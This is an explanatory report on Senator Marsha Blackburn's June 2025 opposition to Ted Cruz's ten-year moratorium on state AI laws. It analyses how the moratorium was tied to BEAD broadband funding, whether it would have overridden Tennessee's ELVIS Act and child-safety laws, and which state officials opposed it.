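# Marsha Blackburn's opposition to the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, June 2025

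## What did Cruz's moratorium require of the states, and how was it tied to broadband money?

In June 2025, Republican senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Ted Cruz of Texas disagreed over whether Congress should stop states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence. Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, put a ten-year moratorium on that enforcement into his party's budget bill. Blackburn objected that it would override state laws protecting children, as well as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law against copying a person's voice or likeness without permission. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July.

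Republicans tried to preempt state AI laws, meaning override them with federal law, through President Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. They were passing the package by budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes normally needed to end debate. But the Byrd Rule keeps out of such bills any provision that doesn't affect the budget, or that affects it only incidentally while pursuing another aim. The Senate parliamentarian advises on which provisions break the rule, and much of the moratorium's odd structure comes from Cruz's effort to get it past her.

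### From a ban to a condition

The House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote the first version, which was released on 11 May, according to Tech Policy Press (2025). The committee approved it on 13 May, and the full House passed the bill on 22 May. The vote was 215 to 214, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. The House bill, as reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), directly barred states and localities from enforcing for ten years any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". The chief exceptions were laws that make AI easier to deploy and laws that apply equally whether or not AI is involved.

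"Automated decision system" was the broadest of these terms. The drafters defined it as a "computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that produces a simplified output, such as "a score, classification, or recommendation", and serves "to materially influence or replace human decision making". A statistical formula that used no AI could therefore qualify if it produced a score that materially influenced someone's decision. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, warned in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the definition could block state oversight of insurance algorithms, autonomous vehicle systems and the models used to set utility rates.

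States could still have passed AI laws, but they could not have enforced them. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Cantwell thought it unlikely that legislatures would keep writing such laws. The existing laws she listed as at risk included Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination, city bans on rent-setting software, and clauses in the privacy laws of 17 states, including Tennessee and Texas, that let consumers opt out of automated profiling.

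The House bill paired the ban with $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its own computer systems. No state would have received any of that money, so nobody could describe the ban as a term of a grant. This was its weakness under the Byrd Rule. Inside Global Tech judged in *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) that the House's blanket preemption would probably have failed the parliamentarian's review. A ban on enforcing state laws is regulation, whatever its effect on the budget, but a grant is spending, and Congress can set terms for it. According to Arnold and Bullock's *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), the provision had to be a "necessary term or condition" of an outlay, and a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws could be one.

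Cruz released a version built on that idea on 5 June. A committee aide said that the Byrd Rule had prompted the change, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition*. The grant program he chose was the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for extending internet access. It is the largest single federal investment in broadband, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program*. A formula sets each state's share. To draw on it, a state must win approval for its initial and final proposals from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD. By December 2024 NTIA had obligated all of the money, legally committing each share to a state, but it still held most of the cash.

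TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces the 5 June text in full. Cruz added $500 million to BEAD and let states spend BEAD money on infrastructure for AI as well as for broadband. He then wrote the moratorium into the BEAD statute at several points:

- Subsection (q) contained the ban itself, in nearly the House's words.
- Subsection (p) stopped NTIA from obligating BEAD money to any state that was not complying with (q).
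- A clause in subsection (g) let NTIA deobligate money, that is, withdraw what it had already committed, from a state that was not complying.
- A clause in subsection (j) made states certify their compliance in their reports to NTIA.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Budget Reconciliation Title Section-by-Section* described the moratorium as a condition on states that received BEAD funds, but subsection (q) did not mention funds. In *The Senate’s AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients*, the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that opposed the moratorium, argued that (q) on its face bound every state, whether or not it took any money, and that the funding clauses only penalized states for breaking a ban already in force. The Center acknowledged that courts might read (q) more narrowly, but its reading fits the 5 June wording better than the committee's does.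 On that reading, Cruz had kept the House ban and added a financial penalty for breaking it.

The Center also predicted that even a true funding condition would probably fail, because its real aim was to change state policy. The parliamentarian disagreed. Over the weekend of 21 June she cleared a revised text, so it would not need 60 votes, as Axios reported in *Senate parliamentarian greenlights AI moratorium* (2025). Two days later, Axios (2025) reported that two things had helped. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had now put a cost on individual parts of the section, and Cruz had reserved $25 million of the new money for NTIA to negotiate bulk contracts for AI infrastructure.

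Cruz published the revision on 25 June. It replaced the word "moratorium" with "temporary pause", though the pause still lasted ten years. More importantly, it changed subsection (q) to bind only a state to which "amounts made available under this section are obligated on or after" the day the bill became law. This ruled out the argument that the ban applied to every state regardless of funding, but left open which money counted.

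### Utah's $317 million

Cruz said the moratorium was tied only to the new $500 million. The Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, described the pause as "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states". To receive a share of the money, a state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws and buy through contracts that NTIA negotiated, or on terms at least as good. A state that declined the money would not have to do either.

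Cantwell thought this was false, and used Utah to explain why. NTIA had obligated $317 million to Utah, which also had a law of the kind the pause covered. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, in effect since May 2024, requires certain businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI. On Cantwell's account, Utah would run into the pause at its next BEAD report even if it wanted none of the new money, because Cruz's text made every recipient certify compliance. Until Utah certified, (p) would stop it from committing the $317 million to its subgrantees, the companies that would build the networks. Every state was in the same position, because none had yet committed money to subgrantees. NTIA could next deobligate Utah's $317 million for noncompliance. It could then offer the money back, but the pause would apply because this would be a new award made after the bill became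 law. If Utah refused, the money could go only to states that had agreed to stop enforcing their AI laws.

The two senators relied on different words, and Cruz's reading depends on the date in (q). In *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025), a spokesperson for his office told Broadband Breakfast that "all BEAD funds have been obligated" and that the CBO had confirmed that the condition applied only to the unobligated $500 million. If so, and if Utah turned down the new money, it would receive nothing after the bill became law, so (q) would never bind it and it could truthfully certify that it was complying.

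Cantwell based her reading on the words "this section" in (p) and (q). Because Cruz was amending the BEAD statute, she took those words to mean the whole statute and all $42.45 billion under it. She also pointed to new wording in (p) that covered money obligated for the spending of "any other subgrantee". In *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), the Center for American Progress made the same argument and added that if NTIA rejected a state's certification, the state would have little recourse except to sue.

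Two lawyers read the clauses in a way that partly supported both senators but was closer to Cantwell's view. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, agreed with Cruz that (p) applied only to the new $500 million and any later appropriations. But the deobligation clause in (g) referred to "grant funds" with no limit of date or source, so in their view it "clearly and unambiguously" covered the old money too. A state that accepted any part of the $500 million and later broke the pause, even by accident, could lose its entire BEAD award. States that refused the new money also faced some risk, because the same clause let NTIA deobligate funds for "an insufficient level of performance" or wasteful spending, as NTIA itself defined these, and any money it then re-awarded would come with the pause as a condition.

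The deobligation is the only weak step in Cantwell's argument. If Utah had refused the new money, it would have had a good argument that it could not breach a rule that did not apply to it, and NTIA would have needed some other ground for taking back the $317 million. A state that did want the new money faced a poor bargain. If NTIA had divided the $475 million left after the set-aside in the same proportions as the original fund, Utah would have put $317 million at risk by accepting about $3.5 million.

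It is unclear how NTIA would have used these powers, but there were grounds for suspicion. NTIA had yet to approve the states' final spending plans, and Tech Policy Press noted in *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* that the agency can and does add new terms when it gives approval. It was already making states redo their bidding under new rules. On the day Cruz published his "optional" program, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NTIA, posted that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", which it could not have done if states were free to decline the program.

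The parliamentarian also had doubts and reopened her review that week. On 27 June she cleared the provision again, on the condition that its terms "only apply to the new $500 million", according to the Democrats' announcement in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Cruz declared the issue settled, but she had asked that the text plainly provide what he had been claiming it already did. Later drafting replaced the vague "this section" with a reference to the exact paragraph that appropriated the $500 million, as in the amendment text published by Senator Blackburn's office, *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*.

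Cruz and Cantwell still disagreed on 30 June, after the pause had been cut to five years. Cruz's office maintained that a state could lose its old BEAD money only if it took some of the new, as Neenan (2025) reported in *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*. The office thereby conceded that every state that took new money would put its old money at risk. Cantwell now argued that Lutnick could force states to take it by refusing to approve any broadband plan that did not include the new funds. Cruz's office replied that she was "still wrong".

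Arnold and Bullock raised another problem, on which the parliamentarian appears not to have ruled. Because (q) was worded as a flat prohibition, an AI company could probably have sued to stop a state from enforcing its law, as airlines have done under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. A state that took the grant would then have answered to private litigants as well as to NTIA. Arnold and Bullock argued that rights for outsiders could not be a necessary term of a grant.

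The provision had cleared the Byrd Rule, but senators could still remove it on the floor. If every Democrat voted to do so, four Republican votes would be enough, and Blackburn had already announced her opposition.

### The case for a pause

Supporters of the moratorium cited the number of state AI bills. Legislators had filed more than 1,000 in 2025, and 28 states and the Virgin Islands had adopted at least 75 measures, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures reported by the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2025). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had complained in May that it was difficult to work out "how to comply with 50 different sets of regulations". Cruz's committee framed the issue as one of self-government, arguing that one state should not be able to set the rules for the whole country.

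Small companies were central to this argument. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a collection of endorsements, the American Innovators Network, which represents startups, called compliance with many state regimes "a complete barrier to entry" for firms on thin budgets. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce agreed that conflicting rules would hurt small businesses most. On this view, state regulation protects the large developers it targets, because they can afford to comply with fifty states' laws and most startups cannot.

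Cruz also told CNBC on 5 June that a patchwork of state laws would drive AI development abroad and "cause America to lose the AI race to China". In its summary, his committee contrasted American entrepreneurship with the "command-and-control policies of Europe" and accused the Biden administration of copying them.

The remaining argument was that good regulation would take time. The National Retail Federation acknowledged that there was much to learn from the states already regulating AI, but wanted their laws suspended while Congress wrote national standards. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the moratorium a compromise that put "getting regulation right over getting it fast".

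Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Tuquero that the talk of chaos was "based on a caricature of state regulation". The figures give her some support. Legislators had passed far fewer measures than they had filed, and PolitiFact found that most of the enacted ones dealt with particular settings such as health care, elections, employment and government's own use of AI. The argument about time also had a gap, because Cruz's provision contained no national standard and no deadline for writing one. If Congress did nothing, a state that had accepted the pause would have had no AI-specific rules to enforce for ten years.

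Supporters' case for a uniform national rule did not fit the optional program Cruz said he was offering. If the pause was optional, California could have declined its share of the $500 million and gone on regulating, and the patchwork of state laws would have survived. Getting a uniform rule required threatening the $42.45 billion broadband fund, which Cruz denied doing. A scholar at the International Center for Law & Economics, quoted in ICLE's *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium*, thought that bad state AI laws deserved a pause but called the link to broadband money "a bad precedent". The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, carried the argument that even threatening the larger fund would not work on California and New York, which were rich enough to forgo the money and keep their laws, while small conservative states with large rural populations needed it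 and would have to give in.

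## Was Blackburn right that it would override the ELVIS Act and child-safety laws?

Blackburn appears to have first objected publicly to the moratorium on 21 May 2025, the day before the House passed its bill and before Cruz had released his version. She was chairing a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of real people. She said that Tennessee needed the ELVIS Act, and that Congress couldn't call for a moratorium on such laws "until we pass something that is federally preemptive", according to the transcript in Lima-Strong's *Senate Holds Hearing On AI Deepfakes and the NO FAKES Act* (2025). She did not object to preemption itself, provided that Congress replaced the state laws with a federal one.

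She made the same case on 18 June at an online press conference with Cantwell (Senate Commerce Committee, *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium*, 2025). She said a moratorium "would prohibit our state from implementing" the ELVIS Act, and that the states were "standing in the gap" until Congress set a national standard. Ten years was too long to leave people exposed, she argued, asking listeners to "think of what would happen to individuals in that period of time". She warned that someone could train AI models on a person's name, image and voice and create "an entire virtual you".

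Blackburn did not name any Tennessee child-safety law that day, and the only children's measure she mentioned was a federal bill. But she had raised the danger to children at the May hearing, citing a 1,325% rise in one year in the number of reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children that involved generative AI. The privacy group EPIC (2025) also described her as worried about state laws on child sexual abuse material. PYMNTS reported that after negotiating with Cruz at the end of June, she said he had agreed to exempt laws that "protect kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals".

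Whether the moratorium would have stopped Tennessee from enforcing these laws depends on how the laws and the moratorium's exceptions were worded.

### What the ELVIS Act prohibits

The ELVIS Act amended a Tennessee statute on the right of publicity, a person's legal right to control commercial use of their name, image, likeness or voice. The original statute, from 1984, covered a person's "name, photograph, or likeness", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024) added voice, which it defined as any sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether the person's actual voice or a simulation.

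The Act is best known for protecting musicians, but it gives the right to "every individual". For a minor, a parent or guardian decides whether to consent. It exempts news, parody and some other uses, so far as the First Amendment protects them. Three kinds of defendant can face a civil suit:

- anyone who knowingly uses a person's name, photograph, voice or likeness without consent to advertise, sell or raise money
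- anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorize it
- anyone who distributes a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not authorize it

The ELVIS Act of 2024 added voices to Tennessee's 1984 law and created two new claims, against publishers and toolmakers. The old statute covered only advertising, merchandise and fundraising, according to the legal guide Right of Publicity Roadmap, but a publisher or toolmaker can now be liable whether or not the use is commercial. Latham & Watkins' *The ELVIS Act* calls this "a novel form of secondary liability" because it reaches companies that did not themselves misuse anyone's voice.

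The ELVIS Act does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Its toolmaker clause refers to an "algorithm, software, tool, or other technology, service, or device", and Latham & Watkins noted that the Act also applies to human soundalikes. Some of the moratorium's critics overlooked this neutral wording, including Cantwell's staff, whose summary of affected state laws said digital-replica laws could be preempted because they "specifically call out AI". That was true of the Illinois and Utah laws in the summary, but not of the ELVIS Act, which was listed beside them. The Act's neutral wording was Tennessee's best argument for an exemption.

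The Act is also narrower than some of Blackburn's remarks suggested. None of the three claims mentions training an AI model on someone's voice, so the Act probably would not have stopped the "virtual you" of her example until somebody published the result or sold a tool for making it. It may not cover general-purpose cloning software either, because the maker of a program that copies any voice a customer uploads could argue that its main function is not to produce a *particular* person's voice. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports told the May hearing that four of the six voice-cloning products his organization examined had no reasonable technical means of checking for consent.

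### The exceptions in each text

The bill the House passed and Cruz's texts of 5 and 25 June used the same words to describe the laws they covered, but their exceptions differed. The House wording below comes from the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), and the 5 June wording comes from the text TCAI published.

| Text | Generally applicable laws | Criminal penalties | Right of publicity |
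|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, 22 May | Exempt if they treat comparable non-AI systems "in the same manner" | Exempt | No wording |
| Cruz, 5 June | Exempt, "such as a body of common law" | No exception | No wording |
| Cruz, 25 June | Exempt | No exception | No wording |

According to MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*, the 25 June text exempted laws that help companies deploy AI and generally applicable laws, such as a ban on fraud, which apply whether or not AI is involved. The Center for American Progress (2025) described these as the only exemptions. Bullock and Arnold listed protection for publicity rights and child-safety laws among the changes in the later 29 June draft.

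The House Rules Committee added the criminal exception shortly before the House voted, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. Cruz left the exception out of his text. Haykel (2025) pointed out the omission the day after Cruz released it, in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a law-by-law analysis for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

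The House drafters and Cruz also put the word "and" between the exception for laws that help companies deploy AI and the exception for general laws. Read literally, this would have exempted a fraud law only if its main purpose was also to help deployment, and almost no fraud law would have qualified. MultiState treated the two as separate exemptions, as did Bullock and Arnold, and a court would probably have done the same.

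The answer also depended on what "generally applicable" meant. Proposals to preempt state AI laws often include the phrase, but experts barely agree on what it covers, as Bullock (2025) wrote in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*. A court could have asked whether a law's wording was neutral, or whether the law fell mainly on AI in practice. The ELVIS Act was more likely to count as generally applicable under the first test than under the second.

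### A singer's two lawsuits

Suppose a Nashville car dealer runs a radio advertisement in the voice of a country singer who never recorded it. The dealer made it with an AI tool that a software company sells as an imitation of her, and the company knows she has not agreed. Suppose also that the moratorium is in force and binds Tennessee. Under Cruz's later text, whether it bound the state would have depended on the state's broadband money. The singer sues the dealer first.

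That claim would probably have survived under all three texts. She would have to prove that the voice is identifiably hers and that the dealer knowingly used it to sell cars without her consent. How the dealer produced the voice would not matter, so a dealer who had hired an impersonator would be just as liable. The dealer could argue that the law restricts what AI may be used for, but the law is easier to see as a rule about advertising. Haykel made a similar point about a Wisconsin law on synthetic media in political advertisements, which a court might have treated as regulating AI's outputs rather than AI itself.

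Even if a court had decided that the claim regulated AI, the singer could have relied on the House bill's exception for general laws, which required equal treatment of comparable non-AI systems. She could have shown that a dealer who spliced her old recordings together with ordinary editing software would face the same liability.

Her second suit, against the software company, would have been much harder to defend. The company's product is clearly an AI system under Cruz's definition, which included any software that operates "in whole or in part" using AI. Making the company pay damages for distributing the product directly restricts that product. Both the House bill and Cruz's text also listed "civil liability" among the requirements that a state could impose on AI systems only through a general law.

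The singer would have replied that the toolmaker clause is a general law because it covers any "technology, service, or device". The company would have answered that only AI can do the job in practice. Under the House bill, she would then have had to find non-AI systems with "comparable functions", and there may be none that can sing a new song in her voice. Cruz's text did not require this comparison, but its only example of a general law was common law, which judges develop through their decisions. Tennessee's legislature created the toolmaker liability in 2024, so it does not much resemble common law.

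Haykel thought the outcome would depend on how much of the statute a court considered. If it considered the whole publicity law, Tennessee could say it had only closed a loophole in rules dating from 1984, but if it considered only the 2024 amendment, the company would have the better argument. Haykel expected litigation and did not predict who would win. Bullock and Arnold were less hopeful for Tennessee, writing that laws like the ELVIS Act "almost exclusively target AI systems and outputs". They were analyzing the 29 June draft, which added a stricter test of "undue or disproportionate burden", but the company could have made the same point about the earlier texts. Their description fits the toolmaker clause well but the advertising claim badly, because people misused singers' names and faces to sell things long before AI.

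Both suits are also uncertain because the plaintiff is a singer, not the state. Under the moratorium, no state could "enforce" its AI laws, and it isn't obvious that a state enforces a law when its courts hear a private claim. If it doesn't, both suits could have gone ahead, and Blackburn would have been wrong about the Act's main remedy. But the reference to civil liability suggests the drafters meant to block private suits as well, and Cantwell's staff assumed they had. Arnold and Bullock explained that a company could raise the moratorium as a defense if a state sued it, and the software company would surely have tried the same defense against the singer.

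The House bill would at least have let Tennessee prosecute some violations, because it exempted any provision "to the extent that" violating it carried a criminal penalty. Under *Tenn. Code § 47-25-1105*, unauthorized use is a Class A misdemeanor as well as a ground for a civil suit, so the state could have prosecuted the dealer, and perhaps the software company, even if the singer could not sue. The singer might have argued that the exemption also covered her civil claims, because the same conduct was a crime, although Haykel thought that only the criminal part of a similar Virginia law would clearly be exempt. Cruz's text removed the exemption, so on this point it was a greater threat to the ELVIS Act than the House bill that Blackburn had first opposed.

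### Cruz's denial

"The text as written does not impact in any way the Elvis Act," Cruz said on 26 June, according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won’t Impact Tennessee Copyright Law*. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming said she would probably side with Cruz if the provision did not affect laws like the ELVIS Act, and Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina was trying to get Cruz and Blackburn to settle the question.

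Cruz argued that the pause applied only to laws aimed at AI. He said it would not affect laws that aren't specific to technology, such as those on consumer protection or intellectual property, according to Axios' *State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (2025). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* made the same claim about "tech-neutral" laws. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, later defended his reading, arguing that adding publicity rights and child safety to the text only "clarifies what was already true".

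This is a good argument for most of the ELVIS Act, because the Act's wording is neutral, it covers human imitators, and it belongs to a forty-year-old branch of law. But Cruz said the text did not affect the Act "in any way". That would be true only if the toolmaker clause were also unaffected, and he did not explain why it would be.

On 27 June his committee, Senate Commerce, went further, announcing in its collection of endorsements that the provision "explicitly preserves" the states' traditional authority over right-of-publicity and likeness laws. This seems to have been premature. The 5 June text contained no such wording, and Bullock and Arnold, who compared the drafts, place it in the version released two days after the announcement. Until then, only the general exception could have protected publicity laws.

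Blackburn also overstated her case. She said the moratorium "would" stop Tennessee from implementing the Act, but her allies were less certain. On the day of her joint press conference with Cantwell, Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee released *State Attorneys General Tell Congress*, which listed the kinds of law the moratorium would preempt. It qualified only digital-replica laws with "possibly". Haykel likewise thought it "possible" that the moratorium would void the ELVIS Act, but "likely" that it would void Colorado's AI act and Utah's disclosure law.

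### Laws that protect children

The risk to child-safety laws depended on whether they created crimes, let victims sue or regulated the design of online platforms.

Criminal laws were the safest from preemption, particularly under the House bill. Cantwell's staff wrote that the moratorium would not preempt criminal penalties for distributing AI-generated deepfakes. That was true of the House bill, but their summary also covered Cruz's 5 June text, which had no criminal exception. Under his version, a ban on possessing or distributing CSAM would probably have survived if it applied equally to photographs and AI-generated images. An offense written only for AI-generated images, or for the software that makes them, would have been at greater risk of preemption. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, warned that her state would be unable to enforce its protections against "deepfake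 AI child pornography", Government Technology reported. She was probably wrong about any general ban on CSAM, but had a reasonable case about provisions specific to AI. The committee's assurance covered "tech-neutral" CSAM laws, so it did not apply to those provisions.

Civil remedies were at greater risk. Cantwell's staff expected the moratorium to block state laws that let people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves, though they said Washington State's version might count as content-neutral and survive. They also listed as at risk a California law that requires social media platforms to provide a way to report such images and to remove them. Christen Price of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation had testified at Blackburn's hearing that criminal penalties and private lawsuits deter abuse better together than alone.

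Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act, if someone publicly posted a fake image of a Tennessee teenager, knowing that the child's parents had not authorized it, the family could sue without showing any commercial purpose. Like the singer's claim against the car dealer, this claim would probably have survived the moratorium, because the Act applies however the image was made. Victims would also have kept their federal protection under the Take It Down Act, because the moratorium applied only to state and local laws. That act, which President Trump had signed two days before the hearing, requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a request.

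The hardest cases were laws on how platforms treat young users. Haykel examined three, from New York, Connecticut and Utah, and judged that the moratorium would "possibly" void each of them. He did not think its drafters meant to reach such laws, but a social media feed arguably counts as an automated decision system because it recommends what to look at next. In Utah's law, the limits on autoplay and infinite scroll have little to do with AI and would probably have been safe, but the limits on algorithmic recommendations might not have been. The committee's promise to protect "tech-neutral" child-safety laws was least useful here, because a law that restricts recommendation algorithms cannot easily be tech-neutral.

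Blackburn's legal objection was therefore strong for the ELVIS Act's toolmaker clause and for civil laws specifically about AI deepfakes, but weak for the Act's advertising claim and for general criminal bans on CSAM. It was unclear whether the moratorium would have overridden limits on children's feeds or, under Cruz's text, AI-specific crimes, and settling this in court might have taken years.

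## Which state officials opposed the moratorium, and did they share her reasons?

Forty attorneys general asked Congress to reject the moratorium five days before Blackburn raised it at her hearing on deepfakes. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, was one of the four who led them. Legislators, governors and associations of local governments also objected over the next six weeks. Most shared Blackburn's complaint that Congress had nothing ready to replace the state laws the moratorium would suspend. Some went further and opposed any federal override of state AI laws, whereas Blackburn was willing to accept one.

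### Attorneys general

The attorneys general sent their letter on 16 May 2025, three days after the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the ban and almost three weeks before Cruz released his version. The version they opposed was therefore a flat ban with no link to broadband money. It also lacked the exception for criminal penalties that the House added just before its vote.

Skrmetti and John Formella of New Hampshire, both Republicans, led the effort with two Democrats, Phil Weiser of Colorado and Charity Clark of Vermont. The list published by the Washington State Office of the Attorney General covers 37 states, the District of Columbia and two territories. It includes California and New York as well as Arkansas, Louisiana and South Carolina, but not Texas, which Cruz represents.

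Their main complaint was that Congress would stop the states from regulating AI without regulating it itself. They wrote that the House amendment "abdicates federal leadership and mandates that all states abandon their leadership", as quoted by The Sun. They counted hundreds of existing and pending laws at risk, from both Republican and Democratic legislatures, and noted that some had been in force for many years, according to the Nashville Scene. They also expected AI to cause unforeseen problems that states would be unable to address for a decade. Blackburn made nearly the same argument at her hearing, saying that Congress should pass its own law before suspending the states' laws.

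Skrmetti put more weight on enforcement when he joined Blackburn, Cantwell and Washington's attorney general, Nick Brown, at a press conference on 18 June. He conceded that older laws already cover some harmful uses of AI and cited two price-fixing cases. He said meat and poultry producers had used AI to fix prices in the Agri Stats case, and landlords had used it to push up rents in the RealPage case. The states "would have an argument under the exception in the moratorium" in such cases, he said, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript. But he saw "no guarantee" that old laws would keep up with new products, and he expected technology companies to argue that the moratorium barred any consumer-protection case if the product had "an AI component".

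The companies would probably have lost that argument in a price-fixing case, because a ban on price-fixing is a general law that applies whether or not competitors use software to collude. But each defendant could still have made the argument, and the state would have had to spend time and money answering it before reaching the merits. The assurance from Cruz's committee that traditional consumer-protection laws were safe would not have prevented that. Skrmetti's other worry was harder to answer. If an AI product harmed people in a way no general law covered, the legislature would have needed to write a specific one, and the moratorium would have stopped him from enforcing it.

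Brown named three Washington laws that he expected to lose:

- a law against deepfakes that imitate political candidates
- a law against sharing fabricated sexual images without consent
- a law against knowingly distributing forged digital likenesses to harm or defraud people

He said all three "would be invalid", but Cantwell's staff thought the law on sexual images might survive. Brown was also promoting a bill to stop social media companies from using algorithms to target children with harmful content, and he expected the moratorium to block that too.

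Brown, a Democrat, came closest to Blackburn's position because he also objected to Congress preempting state AI laws before it had passed federal protections. He said "we all recognize" that the federal government can preempt state regulation of AI, but that it shouldn't do so "when there's no other protections at the federal level".

### Republican governors

Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson on 27 June, asking them to take the moratorium out of the budget bill. They included Bill Lee of Tennessee, who had signed the ELVIS Act, and the governors of Thune's and Johnson's home states, South Dakota and Louisiana. The parliamentarian had cleared the provision again earlier that day, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill*. The governors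 could therefore no longer hope that the Byrd Rule would remove it.

They praised the rest of the bill for its tax cuts and border security, and said they shared President Trump's "vision of American AI dominance". Blackburn also supported the bill and wanted only the moratorium removed.

The governors said the provision would "strip the right of any state to regulate this technology in any way". That description matched the House ban more closely than the draft Cruz had published two days earlier, which he interpreted as optional. The governors also ignored the exception for general laws.

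The governors' examples came mainly from Arkansas, where Sanders had signed three AI measures that year. The Arkansas Governor's Office's *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress to Remove AI Regulatory* lists them as Act 927, on intellectual property in AI; Act 159, on using a person's likeness in AI without consent; and Act 977, which extended the state's law on child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. They also cited Utah's AI disclosure law, which was at risk.

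Act 977 was probably at less risk from the moratorium than Sanders suggested. In *America Can't Wait 10 Years to Regulate AI*, a Washington Post opinion piece that week, she wrote that under the moratorium states like hers "would be unable to ban AI child pornography for a full decade". Act 977 added AI images to a general criminal law, so it would probably have survived if a court considered that law as a whole.

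Sanders shared Blackburn's concern for children and for people whose likenesses others copy, and praised her for opposing the provision. But Sanders was more pessimistic about Congress than Blackburn, who wanted the states to fill the gap until Congress set a national standard. Sanders predicted that Congress "would be paralyzed by industry lobbying and fail to act", and cited its "glacial movement" on protecting children from social media. Blackburn's own experience gave this prediction some support, since she was still trying to pass her Kids Online Safety Act.

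On the day of the governors' letter, more than 100 organizations, many of them child-safety groups, also asked congressional leaders to remove the provision. Blackburn's office posted their letter on her Senate website. The organizations warned that the moratorium would block state rules on sexualized AI companions and on the algorithms that recommend social media content to children.

### Legislators and local governments

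State legislators wrote to Congress on 3 June, two days before Cruz released his text, so they too were responding to the House bill. Their letter had 260 signers from all 50 states: 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to MacKenzie in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. The lead signers were Brandon Guffey, a Republican representative from South Carolina, and Liz Larson, the Democratic leader in South Dakota's Senate.

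The legislators said the moratorium would "cut short democratic discussion of AI policy in the states". The Transparency Coalition's *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* quotes them welcoming Congress's interest in AI and offering to work with it, but arguing that its long inaction on privacy and social media was a reason not to suspend state laws while waiting for federal ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that helped organize the letter, was open to narrower preemption. Its president, Brad Carson, said there was "room for a debate" on overriding a targeted set of state laws if Congress passed a federal framework at the same time, a position Blackburn could have accepted.

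The group also hosted a press conference on 26 June, the day after Cruz published his revised text. Eight Republican legislators from six states took part, and several argued that the moratorium was unconstitutional as well as unwise. Senator Heidi Balderree of Utah said federal interference with the states was "a constitutional issue" and "not simply a nuisance", according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*. Representative Doug Fiefia, also of Utah, who had spent five years at Google, called a decade "a lifetime in technology".

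Tennessee state senator Bo Watson had worked on the ELVIS Act, the law Blackburn was trying to save, but his argument relied on the states' authority. He said that states should defend their right to regulate AI because the industry has a "particular impact at the local level". He also suspected that most members of Congress "weren't really aware this was in the bill", according to *State lawmakers blast proposed US moratorium on AI enforcement* (Swift and Whitford, 2025).

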